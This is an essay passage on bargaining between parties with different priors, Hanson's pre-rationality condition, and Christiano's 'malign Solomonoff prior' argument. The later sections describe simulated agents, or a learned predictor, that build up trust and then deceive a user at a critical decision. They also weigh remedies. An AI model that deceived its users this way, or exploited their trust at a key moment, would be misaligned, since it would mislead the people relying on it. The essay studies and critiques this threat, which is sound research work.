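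A might agree to the default before it knows its odds, though. If its chance of winning is equally likely to turn out to be 0.7 or 0.3, it expects 0.5 from the default and 0.4 from fighting, and so does B. Both should therefore sign at that stage, but the agreement will last only if the party that turns out to be stronger can't withdraw.

### Professing a convenient prior

Without such an agreement, A gains by sounding confident. If A convinced B that A's chance of winning was 0.9, B would expect to gain nothing from a fight and would have no reason to refuse even a tiny share. B has the same motive, and each knows this about the other.

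The two parties might average their stated probabilities that A will win and divide the prize accordingly. If A puts its own chance at 0.7 and B puts it at 0.4, the average is 0.55. But if A claims 0.9, the average rises to 0.65, so A gains 0.05 of the prize for every 0.1 it exaggerates. B can retaliate by stating a lower chance for A. If both exaggerate as far as they can, A says 1 and B says 0, and they end up at even odds without having learned anything from each other.

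The average also has to be binding, because at 0.55 A gets less than the 0.6 it privately expects from a fight. Whether A should still expect 0.6 depends on why B's figure differs. B may have evidence that A hasn't seen or, like Ana in the first section, may only have started from a different prior. Game theorists usually rule out the second possibility by assuming that everyone shares a prior. The next section considers Robin Hanson's argument that everyone should.

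### Agreeing on a model

Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, doubts that AI systems bargaining on behalf of their owners will share a prior by default. Even if two developers each give their system a reasonable prior, the systems can fail to reach a deal because the priors differ. He calls this the "prior selection problem".

Bargaining can end badly when the parties have different priors. Suppose one party threatens another, and the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself, and should give in if it thinks the chance of that is above 20%. A threatener who believes the target puts the chance at 30% expects it to give in, and so makes the commitment. If the target actually puts the chance at 10%, it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat.

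This couldn't happen if both sides used the same prior and knew it. At 30% the target would give in, and at 10% the threatener wouldn't commit to the threat. A shared prior prevents the disaster but can still allow extortion, so the target has a motive to argue for the lower figure.

Clifton proposes that the two sides report their models of the situation, combine them, and base a deal on the result. To discourage lying, each side refuses to combine the models if the other's report is too far from its own model. He tested this by simulating a version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and both do worst if neither does. Each player has its own noisy estimate of the payoffs and uses it to judge who should give way. If the players don't communicate, neither gives way in a quarter of games. Under his proposal, they average their estimates when these differ by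 less than a cutoff, and otherwise each acts on its own estimate.

Suppose A and B apply a cutoff to the prize. A believes, correctly, that its chance of winning is 0.6. B honestly reports its own estimate of A's chance, which is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. They average the two figures if these are within 0.2 of each other, and fight otherwise.

| A claims | A's average payoff, no cutoff | Chance of a fight with the cutoff | A's average payoff with the cutoff |
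|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 20% | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 60% | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.58 |

With the cutoff, the most A can gain by lying falls from 0.20 to 0.05. But A still does best to claim 0.8, and the two then fight in 40% of cases. If each of them lost 0.4 from a fight instead of 0.1, A would do best to tell the truth. Refusing to deal with a suspected liar therefore works well only when both sides have a lot to lose from a fight. Clifton accepts that some refusals are needed to keep the parties honest, so they will sometimes fail to agree on a model.

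Agreeing on a model may not prevent conflict either, because the model may predict a fight. Clifton cites the political scientist James Fearon, who showed in 1995 that states can rationally go to war when they won't reveal how strong they are or can't credibly promise not to attack later. The developers would also need to coordinate on training their systems to use the procedure, and they face a prior selection problem of their own.

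The parties could agree on a formula that turns the evidence they both see into a prior, instead of reporting their own beliefs. Neither could then change the result by misstating its beliefs. As with any convention, though, they would have to agree on the formula before they knew whom it would favour.

### Lying about preferences

A fixed prior stops A from gaining by claiming 0.9, but A can lie about other things. Under the even-odds default, for example, A might say that a fight would cost it nothing. Its minimum demand would then rise from 0.4 to 0.5, and the middle of the range from 0.5 to 0.55.

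*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows how far parties can exploit a bargaining system by lying about their preferences, rather than their priors. A default point is what each party gets if the talks fail. Armstrong asks whether it helps to fix this point from outside, so that nobody's statements can affect it.

Suppose two partners are choosing a project, and each gets 0.4 if they can't agree.

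| Project | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A standard rule, due to John Nash, multiplies the two parties' gains over the default point and picks the project with the largest product. Here it picks Y, whose product is 0.16, against 0.05 for each of the others. But if A claims that Y and Z are worth less than 0.4 to it, only X seems to benefit both, so the rule picks X. B still gains slightly over the default point and may think it got a good deal. (If the rule can also choose lotteries between projects, A must claim to dislike Y and Z more strongly.) If B also lies in the same way to get Z, no project seems to benefit both, and each party gets 0.4 instead of the 0.8 it could have had.

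A can lie safely only if A knows B's preferences and B believes A. If X is really worth only 0.3 to B, A's lie leaves them both with 0.4. Armstrong leaves open whether lying still helps a liar who doesn't know what the other party wants.

A cleverer rule can't solve the problem completely. In an earlier post, *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong assumes that the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome, which means that no alternative would help one party without hurting the other, and that it treats the parties alike when their positions are symmetric. He then compares two disputes. Each pair of numbers in the table gives an option's value to the first party and to the second.

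| True values, first dispute | True values, second dispute | Stated values, both disputes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If everyone is honest, each party gets 0.95 in the first dispute and 0.55 in the second. Suppose instead that the second party lies in the first dispute and the first party lies in the second. The stated values are then identical, so the rule must give both disputes the same answer. Judged by the stated values, a Pareto-optimal answer is either the option (0.95, 0.4) or a lottery between it and one of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every such answer benefits one of the liars. If it gives (0, 1) some chance, the second party gets more than 0.95 in the first dispute. Otherwise, the first party gets at least 0.6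 in the second dispute instead of 0.55.

The parties can remove the incentive to lie by tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, but the result isn't Pareto-optimal. With the three projects, each partner would get 0.7 on average instead of the 0.8 both could have had from Y. Armstrong suggests in *Lying in negotiations* that every rule immune to lying may be a variant of this one, and that a rule which captures more of the gains from trade is also easier to exploit.

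### Rules that work whatever the prior

Another way to discourage lying is to make it waste some of what the parties are bargaining over. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that a party should accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other party also gets less than the first party considers fair. Suppose A thinks a fair division gives it 0.6 and B 0.4, B thinks they should have half each, and a fight would ruin both. If both follow the rule, they can settle on slightly under 0.5 for A and slightly under 0.4 for B, and the rest goes to waste. If A insisted that 0.8 was fair, more would go to waste and A would get no more, because B won't take less than half unless A does too.

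Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) use waste more systematically in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information with the Help of Delay*. A buyer values an item at *v*, and providing it costs the seller *c*. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and each party knows only its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary, unsubsidised rule can guarantee a trade whenever *v* exceeds *c*. Many rules also require each party to have a prior about the other's number, and may work only if the parties first agree on those priors.

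Under Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule, both parties report their numbers and trade at the price halfway between them, but only after a delay. They wait until the trade has lost so much of its value that only a fraction *v* − *c* of it is left. If the seller reports *c* and the buyer reports $\hat v$, the buyer's payoff is

$$(\hat v - c)\left(v - \frac{c+\hat v}{2}\right)$$

The first factor is the fraction left after the delay, and the second is the buyer's profit at the agreed price. The slope of this payoff with respect to $\hat v$ is $v - \hat v$, so the buyer does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the seller reports. The same is true for the seller. Neither party needs a prior about the other, so neither can gain by manipulating one.

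If *v* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.2, the price is 0.5 and 60% of the value remains, so each party gets 0.18. If the buyer instead claims a value of 0.6, the price falls to 0.4, but the longer delay leaves only 40% of the value, so the buyer gets 0.16. Drawing a price at random between 0 and 1, and trading only if both parties accept it, would give them the same payoffs on average.

The protection uses up much of the gain from trade. Honest parties in this example get 0.36 between them, out of a possible 0.6. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk show that two parties never lose more than a quarter of the largest gain any trade could produce, but the delay destroys most of a small gain, including 90% of it when *v* − *c* is 0.1. If all values of *v* and *c* are equally likely, the parties lose half the gains from trade on average. A fixed price of 0.5 would lose only a quarter of them and wouldn't reward lying.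 But whoever chose that price would need some idea of the likely values, because no trade could happen if *v* and *c* were both above 0.5.

The parties also have to stick to the delay. Once they have reported their numbers, they both know what the trade is worth and would rather trade immediately. If they expected to do so, they would no longer have a reason to report honestly. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk solve this problem with a series of alternating offers in which a party who tries to trade too early loses its whole share.

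A rule of this kind prevents lies but doesn't resolve honest disagreement. In the dispute over the prize, A sincerely expects 0.6 from a fight and B expects 0.5. If both report truthfully, their reports imply nothing to gain from a deal, and the parties fight.

A less damaging contest could help them. Suppose they let a mock battle decide who gets the prize, and each loses only 0.01 by taking part. A then expects 0.69 and B expects 0.59, so each prefers this to a real fight, even though they disagree on the odds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, studies changes of this general kind, which it calls "safe Pareto improvements". These changes make every party better off whatever its original strategy, and they don't require agreement about what is fair. But A and B must each believe that the mock battle gives them the same chance of winning as a real fight would. The Center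 also warns that a party may already have committed to something that rules out such an arrangement.

### Ignoring what the other side does

After A and B accept even odds, they still have to choose a share between 0.4 and 0.6. If A announces that it will fight unless it gets at least 0.59, B does best to accept the remaining 0.41. The announcement works only if A would stick to it whatever B did next, and B could have protected itself by making such an announcement first.

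An agent that is good at sticking to announcements is called updateless. It chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, then follows that policy even if later information makes a different action look better. Suppose someone who can predict a person's choices tosses a fair coin. On tails he will give her $1,000, but only if she would have paid him $100 on heads. Once the coin lands heads, she gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless person pays.

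This is consistent with Good's theorem that a reasoner never expects to do better by ignoring information. The theorem assumes that nobody else reacts to whether she will use the information, but a rival in a negotiation does react.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, uses the game of Chicken to explain the difficulty. A player who waits to see what her rival does can always avoid a crash, but a rival who knows this can control her by refusing to give way. If she commits to going ahead regardless, the rival may give way instead, but if both players do this, they crash.

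Soto argues that no rule independent of priors settles how much dependence to allow. An example in Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* shows why. Alice loses nothing if her rival gives way, 1 if she gives way, and 10 if they crash. A normal rival predicts her perfectly and goes ahead if and only if she would then give way. A "crazy" rival always goes ahead. If *p* is the chance that her rival is crazy, she loses 10*p* on average if her policy is never to give way. If her policy is to give way whenever the rival goes ahead, she loses 1, because both kinds of rival will go ahead.

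She should therefore refuse to give way if *p* is below 10%. Someone who puts it at 5% and someone who puts it at 15% should adopt opposite policies, and neither can look for more evidence without first deciding whether to let it affect her.

In the comments on Soto's essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn everything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says this doesn't remove the problem. Alice can watch her rival go ahead and still refuse to give way, but whether she should depends on her prior.

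Yudkowsky and Soto also disagree about whether very intelligent AI systems would find a way to coordinate. Yudkowsky expects them to. Soto replies that some tasks don't get easier as everyone becomes more capable. A Go player that improves will beat a fixed opponent more often, but not a copy of itself. Smarter bargainers will likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat.

Another commenter suggests letting one's actions depend on what one works out by thinking, but not on what one observes. Nobody would then have a reason to commit before thinking. Soto doubts that the two kinds of information can always be separated. He also points out that a rival might not follow this rule, and might gain by committing before thinking about what others will do.

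Macé and his co-authors address a different weakness of early commitments: the agent may not have thought of everything. Suppose Alice commits to never giving way because it hasn't occurred to her that a rival might be crazy, and then her rival goes ahead anyway. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she would have started with had she thought of crazy rivals, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. If it gives equal probability to the two types of rival, she would lose 5 on average by never giving way, so she gives way and loses 1.

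A normal rival can exploit this by going ahead in order to make her think of crazy rivals. She then gives way to someone who would have given way to her if she had been closed-minded. He manipulates her by suggesting a possibility, without stating any probability.

| Alice's policy | Loss to a normal rival | Loss to a crazy rival |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 0 | 10 |
| Open-minded | 1 | 1 |

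Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can't follow the best policy under its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They describe a compromise in which the agent revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't expose it to exploitation. In this game, that means never giving way, even to a crazy rival. But they prefer to accept some exploitation, because an agent that takes its revised prior seriously shouldn't follow a policy that is bad according to that prior.

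Soto doesn't think open-mindedness escapes the trade-off. He thinks it helps to identify which partial commitments look safest given what we now know about such games. A defender of open-mindedness replies in the same discussion that if Alice knows of a specific way rivals might punish her for it, and thinks this likely enough, the open-minded approach can itself require her to stop revising her policy. If she knows of none, it would be arbitrary to assume that open-mindedness will hurt her. But she still needs a prior to judge what is likely enough, and a rival who can suggest possibilities to her can influence that judgement too.

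## When others may have shaped the reasoner's own prior

A and B, the rivals in the last section, may have disagreed about who would win a fight only because they started from different priors. Each could ask where its own prior came from. A person's starting beliefs depend partly on her genes and upbringing, and a robot's depend on its programmer. If somebody else set a reasoner's prior for a purpose, and she falls back on it to avoid relying on one source, she is relying on another.

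### Hanson's condition

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2006) proposed a test of whether a prior fits what its owner believes about its origin. Standard models can't represent such beliefs, because everyone in them knows everyone's prior for certain. Hanson imagines an earlier stage, at which a person doesn't yet know which priors she and others will receive. Her pre-prior is the set of probabilities she holds at that stage, about both the world and how priors are assigned. The stage is hypothetical and serves to express her beliefs about how people come to have the priors they do.

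Let $q_i$ be person *i*'s pre-prior, and let $p_1$ to $p_N$ be the priors that *N* people receive. Hanson calls person *i* pre-rational if, for every event *E*,

$$q_i(E \mid p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

So if her prior gives rain a 90% chance, then the fact that she received that prior should itself make rain 90% likely.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and each morning a maker gives a new robot a prior of either 90% or 10% for rain that day. Two robots with different makers each get 90%. The first robot's maker chose by tossing a coin. The coin has nothing to do with the weather, so it rains on only half of the days when a robot gets 90% this way, and the robot should move to 50%. The second robot's maker consulted a good weather station, and it rains on nine in ten of the days when she installs 90%, so that robot can keep its prior.

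Both makers chose their robot's prior, so a robot can't decide what to do just by learning that someone chose its prior. It needs to know how the choice varied with the weather, as the table shows.

| How the maker chooses | Installs 90% before rainy days | Installs 90% before dry days | Right credence for a robot with 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good weather station | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Poor barometer | 60% | 40% | 60% |
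| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always installs 90%, to sell umbrellas | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| One in five sells umbrellas, the rest have good stations | 92% | 28% | 77% |

Hanson was writing about disagreement, but his condition also covers manipulation by the umbrella seller. In the last row, the robot doesn't know which kind of maker it had and ends up at 77%, the same figure as in the first section for a report of 90% when a third of such reports were manipulative. A robot that doubts its maker should therefore discount its own prior just as it would discount a stranger's.

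Hanson also mentions a person who is convinced that fleas sing, then learns that an experimenter altered her brain to give her odd beliefs. In a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines a probe that randomly changes someone's prior. That person would probably want to reverse the change.

His main result concerns other people's priors. Suppose two sisters have the same evidence about a business, but one inherited a gene that makes her 70% confident it will succeed, and the other inherited one that makes her 30% confident. If the first sister is pre-rational, success must have a 70% chance given that she got the optimistic gene and her sister the pessimistic one, and a 30% chance given the reverse. But which sister gets which gene doesn't depend on the business's prospects, so the two chances should be equal.

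She can keep her 70% only if she believes that she would have been optimistic exactly when optimism was warranted, and that her sister's prior doesn't track the truth in this way. Hanson summarises this belief as "my prior had special origins", and few people have grounds for it. He concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

This complicates the example of Ana, who put 50% on a late delivery without looking at any evidence. A listener who starts at 20% still learns nothing about the supplier from Ana's figure. But if the listener's 20% is equally arbitrary, she has no better reason to keep it than to adopt Ana's.

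### Objections to pre-rationality

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2018) finds Hanson's argument attractive but doubts that it works as it stands. He discusses several objections by Wei Dai, who devised the example of the robot whose maker tosses a coin.

One is that the condition seems to require a rational creator. Evolution isn't one, so perhaps nobody can be pre-rational. Hanson replies that people can take account of what they have since learned about their origins. If *B* is that background information, the condition becomes

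$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \ldots, p_N, B) = p_i(E \mid B)$$

On Demski's reading, someone who learns that chance made her more optimistic than other people should adjust her optimism towards the human average. This doesn't require her to suppose that her genes were reasoning.

A more serious difficulty is that the condition doesn't determine which prior the reasoner should move to. Suppose the coin-toss robot didn't know that it rains on half of all days. It could then adopt a pre-prior that gives rain a 90% chance whichever way the coin fell. That pre-prior agrees with the robot's actual prior and fails only for the 10% prior it might have had. The robot can see that something is wrong, but its obvious correction leads back to 90%.

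In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Wei Dai (2009) suggests how robots in mirror-image positions could settle on the same probability. The robot that starts at 90% for rain can reason that if it moved to 50%, the robot it would have been with 10% would do the same, and that 50% is the only number for which this holds. The argument fails if the maker was choosing between 90% and 30%, because the positions are then not symmetrical. It also ignores how often it actually rains, so in a place where it rains one day in five, both robots would settle on the wrong figure.

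In the discussion below Demski's essay, Hanson says he was only adding one more constraint on rational belief, and that a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point is too much to ask. That seems a fair defence of the constraint, but someone who discovers that a manipulator chose her prior needs a number to replace it with.

In a more practical case from Demski, cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's memory. Its designer can give it beliefs about this kind of damage, so that it can recognise and repair a corrupted belief as long as enough of its memory survives. If a manipulator could rewrite both the belief about rain and the robot's beliefs about its maker, the robot would have nothing left to base the repair on.

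A participant in the same discussion contrasts Hanson's argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that justification has to stop somewhere. A reasoner judges the origin of her prior using beliefs, such as her trust in genetics, that themselves depend on that prior. If a biased origin were always enough to disqualify a belief, she would have no beliefs left to detect bias with. So, on this view, she needn't abandon a prior just because a biased process produced it.

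I think this objection is right, but it protects less than it may seem to. The coin-toss robot can keep its trust in its sensors and its knowledge of coins, and use them to correct one number without rejecting everything its maker gave it. The objection is stronger when a person knows that something biased her but not in which direction or by how much. She then has no particular correction to make, although she may have reason to be less confident.

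Another objection is that averaging arbitrary priors won't make them any less arbitrary, but it can still reduce expected error. One commenter imagines that everyone rolls a die at birth for each proposition and starts with a probability of a tenth of the roll. The average is 35%, which has no more connection with the truth than a single roll. Moving to 35% nevertheless reduces a person's expected squared error by 0.029, the variance of the starting probabilities, whether the proposition is true or false. (Someone who rolled a six for a true proposition would do worse by moving, but she doesn't know her roll was lucky.) The gain is small, and a little evidence would help more.

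Wei Dai also asks why the argument should apply only to beliefs. People didn't choose their preferences any more than they chose their priors, so the same reasoning seems to imply that everyone should want the same things, which he considers absurd. Hanson answers that beliefs are about the world, which stays the same when the believer changes, while values are about the person who has them.

Experience will correct many bad priors without the reasoner having to set them aside. The robot that gives rain a 90% chance will notice dry days. But *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes a robot whose drunk programmer typed in a random level of optimism. It learns to predict the world accurately, but the bias still affects its views on anything it doesn't know. A maker who wanted to steer a robot would do best to tamper with its beliefs about things it can't check,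 or can check only once.

### The universal prior

If the makers of priors can't be trusted, a reasoner might want one that nobody made. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a candidate that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what will be observed. A program *L* bits long gets a weight of $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves it. The probability of a sequence of observations is then the total weight of all the programs that print it:

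$$M(x) = \sum_{\text{programs that print } x} 2^{-L}$$

Someone who has seen 0101 can predict the next digit by comparing the weight of the programs that continue with 0 to the weight of those that continue with 1.

This universal prior comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the process that really generates the data has a program of *K* bits, and gives the observations a probability of $\mu(x)$. That program's weight is part of the total, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K}\mu(x)$, and therefore

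$$-\log_2 M(x) \le -\log_2 \mu(x) + K$$

The left side is the reasoner's total error in bits, measured by the logarithmic score. It exceeds the total error of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most *K* bits, however long she predicts.

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly. It also depends on the choice of programming language, much as the cube buyer's default depended on whether she thought about length or volume. If translating from one language to another takes *c* bits, the weights can differ by a factor of up to $2^c$. Defenders reply that different versions converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that these replies conflict, because a reasoner who switches to an approximation may lose the convergence.

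### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who designed the reputation protocol for strangers described earlier, argued that even this prior could be manipulated. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out his argument at length.

The shortest way to print something may be indirect. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every character of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is a single command that passes the text of an ordinary Python program to ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a camera will record might work by simulating a world that doesn't contain the camera.

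Some very short programs describe whole worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes. Xu guesses that another 8 bytes could specify a starting pattern from which intelligent life would evolve, and 2 more could specify a rule for reading an output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. He estimates that a program for a world with intelligent agents would likely take between 10 and 1,000 bytes in total.

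Agents in such a world might discover that its laws are simple. They could then infer that the universal prior gives considerable weight to a hypothesis that combines their world with a rule for reading an output from it. If they want to affect other worlds, they could look for users of the prior who face important decisions, simulate those users' surroundings, and make the cells likely to be read as output match what the users see.

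Each new observation then eliminates programs that predicted something else, while the agents' program survives. When an important decision arrives, the agents change its output. The program might predict, for example, that disaster will follow unless the user builds a certain machine. If it has most of the remaining weight, the user will believe the prediction.

The user only works out what various programs would print, and the agents never contact her. The agents decide for their own reasons to deceive her at the right moment, so the program doesn't need an extra line for this, which would make it longer and reduce its weight.

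### What would have to be true

The agents' program competes with an honest one that describes the user's own world and specifies where her camera is in it. The table compares them using invented numbers. A choice that the agents make only one time in a thousand lowers the weight of their hypothesis by a factor of about $2^{10}$, or about 10 bits.

| What the hypothesis must specify | Honest program, bits | Agents' program, bits |
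|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions of a world | 400 | 400 |
| The camera, or an output the agents can control | 100 | 20 |
| That the agents decide to try (1 in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| That they match this user's data (1 in 10¹⁸) | – | 60 |
| Total | 500 | 490 |

A lead of 10 bits gives the agents' program 1,024 times the weight of the honest one, or 99.9% of their combined weight. If the agents spread their efforts over a million times as many users, their program would need another 20 bits, putting it 10 bits behind and giving the honest program 99.9%. The result depends on small differences between large quantities that nobody knows how to estimate.

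Xu thinks the agents have an advantage in the last row. They can ignore worlds whose version of the universal prior gives them little weight. He guesses this would leave them with between one in a million and one in a billion worlds to consider. They can also ignore all but perhaps one decision in a thousand. Together, these two restrictions save 30 to 40 bits. Without that saving, the honest program in the table would win easily.

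He also compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes for the agents' world with the information in the observations of anyone making such a decision, which is about a million bytes. This comparison is less persuasive because the agents' short program doesn't contain those million bytes, and its agents still have to produce them for this user rather than another.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) lists what else the argument requires. Life has to evolve fairly early in the agents' world, since specifying a late moment in that world's history may take many bits. The agents must have enormous computing power and care about worlds they will never see. They may also have to coordinate with agents in other simple worlds who want something different. Xu suggests that a hundred equally influential worlds could each make an attempt with a 1% chance. Finally, the user's world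 must be computable, and preferably simple, or the agents would have to simulate far more worlds to include it.

The agents can't see which part of their world the program reads out, so they have to guess. Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar problem, because it must pick out one camera from a universe.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises another difficulty. The agents live inside a computable program, so they can't compute the universal prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. A reply in the same discussion points out that people can often understand a calculation well enough to influence its result without being able to carry it out. A real user could only use an approximation of the prior, and the agents might be able to simulate that approximation.

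The guarantee on total error offers little protection against a single harmful mistake. When the agents in the table finally make their false prediction, the user loses only about 10 of the 500 bits the guarantee allows. The mistake also refutes their program, but by then she may have built the machine. The Influence Limiter had the same weakness against patient attackers.

### Whether the user is under attack

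Wyeth was once sceptical of the whole argument for a different reason. If the universal prior is a good guide to what is likely, and it gives a high probability to simulators who are about to intervene, then the user is probably in such a simulation and should expect the intervention rather than ignore it. Suppose that of every ten beings with the same observations as her, nine live in simulations that will change at noon. She should then be 90% confident that something odd will happen at noon, even if the simulators want her to think so.

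This is the strongest reply to Christiano, because under it manipulating the user is no different from informing her. The prosecutor's judge was safe for a similar reason, as long as her prior was accurate.

Wyeth changed his mind because he came to think that the universal prior mistakenly treats its data as a string of symbols that could have come from anywhere, such as the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. A user already knows that the predictor is part of the world, but the honest program still has to use bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to something that reasons. The agents get most of this information without using extra bits, because they care only about influencing decision-makers.

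Suppose that 30 of the 100 bits the honest program uses to find the camera only specify that the camera belongs to a reasoner. If the prior already included that fact, the honest program's total would fall to 470 bits, and it would have about a million times the weight of the agents' program. On these figures, the agents' program led only because the prior mistakenly left that fact out. The user who believed the agents would have been wrong by her own standards, given what she knows about herself.

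The correction may be smaller than 30 bits, though. Wyeth points out that a program can specify intelligence by describing the agents' world and letting intelligence evolve in it, so the honest program shouldn't need many more bits for this than the agents' hypothesis needs for their laws of physics. He finds no obvious logical flaw in Christiano's argument, but he guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice, partly because the agents' hypothesis loses weight over time. If it gives an even chance of interference at each important decision, ten decisions without interference reduce its odds by a factor of about a thousand, although it would lose less weight if the agents waited longer to interfere.

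*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. A reasoner faces much the same problem if she thinks that many simulated copies of her may exist, run by beings who want to influence her choices. So she can't necessarily escape it by weighting hypotheses differently.

She might try to protect herself by refusing to be influenced. If the agents expected her to ignore them, they would have no reason to try, much as nobody gains by threatening the updateless agents of the last section. The discussion below Wyeth's essay includes this suggestion and a good answer to it. She needs a model of her situation to work out what the agents would do, and that model comes from the prior she is trying to protect herself against. To her, the agents' hypothesis would look like any other belief about how the world works.

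### What the proposed remedies would cost

A change to the prior can reduce accuracy far more if it excludes a true hypothesis than if it only lowers that hypothesis's weight. If the reasoner cuts the weight of a true hypothesis by a factor of a million, she loses at most 20 bits, however long she goes on predicting. If she excludes it, her losses may keep growing. For example, if the best remaining hypothesis is worse by a hundredth of a bit per observation, she will have lost 10,000 bits after a million observations.

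If Wyeth's diagnosis is right, the remedy that loses the least accuracy is to build into the prior the fact that a reasoner inside the world is using it to predict. The loss should be almost zero, because the fact is true. But a prior that describes its own user exactly must also describe how she computes it, and no program can compute the universal prior. A version for real machines would have to describe an approximation, and Wyeth isn't sure whether the original argument applies to approximations.

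Another remedy is to penalise slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a "speed prior", which favours data that a computer can produce quickly. In a simple version, a program's weight halves each time its running time doubles. A world that has to run for $10^{30}$ steps before its agents can act would then lose about 100 bits. But the honest program in the table also has to run a universe until the camera appears, so it might lose as much, and fast approximations would outweigh both.

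Commenters on Wyeth's essay disagree about whether that matters. One prefers to consider only programs below a fixed length and running time, and notes that the error guarantee still holds relative to the best of these. Scientists also mostly predict with approximations. Another commenter replies that the limits would exclude the true laws of our universe, and that the search might then settle on a short, efficient program that is itself a learning system with its own goals. The speed penalty may therefore replace one manipulator with another, since such a program could predict well for years and then mislead the user when it mattered.

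The reasoner could also guard against the worst case over a set of priors, as robust Bayesians do. But if the set is wide enough to allow for every possible manipulator, it will probably include, for each available action, some hypothesis on which that action is a disaster, so she may end up doing nothing.

Another approach relies on human judgement about which hypotheses are plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* discusses Christiano's own proposal of this kind for machine learning systems. The system looks for background assumptions that people find plausible and that also explain the data, then learns to make the predictions people would make if they accepted those assumptions. A hypothesis about scheming agents in the Game of Life could affect the predictions only if people found it plausible. But people might also reject a true hypothesis because they can't understand it or because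 it strikes them as absurd, and the system would then predict less well.

A further step would be to drop programs entirely and build the prior from what a user believes. She states probabilities for various claims, and the system works out what else they imply. For example, she might put 70% on the water in a pond being clean, and 90% on the statement that either the water isn't clean or the fish will live. To be consistent, she must put between 60% and 90% on the fish living. The system would also assume that her opinions are roughly coherent and don't change much from one second to the next. No hypothesis in this prior is a simulated world, so none can contain Christiano's agents.

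This proposal is only a sketch, and its coherence rules might bring back the old problem. If the system must choose between rules of inference and prefers simpler ones, it is again weighting something very like programs by their length.

It would also give up the universal prior's greatest strength, its ability to eventually learn any computable pattern, including patterns nobody has thought of. A few opinions narrow the range for the fish only to 60% to 90%, and a program that had studied ponds could do much better. If the user is wrong about something basic, the system will start out wrong as well. If a persuasive friend has talked her into astrology, the system will inherit that belief and can correct it only where her other beliefs count against it.
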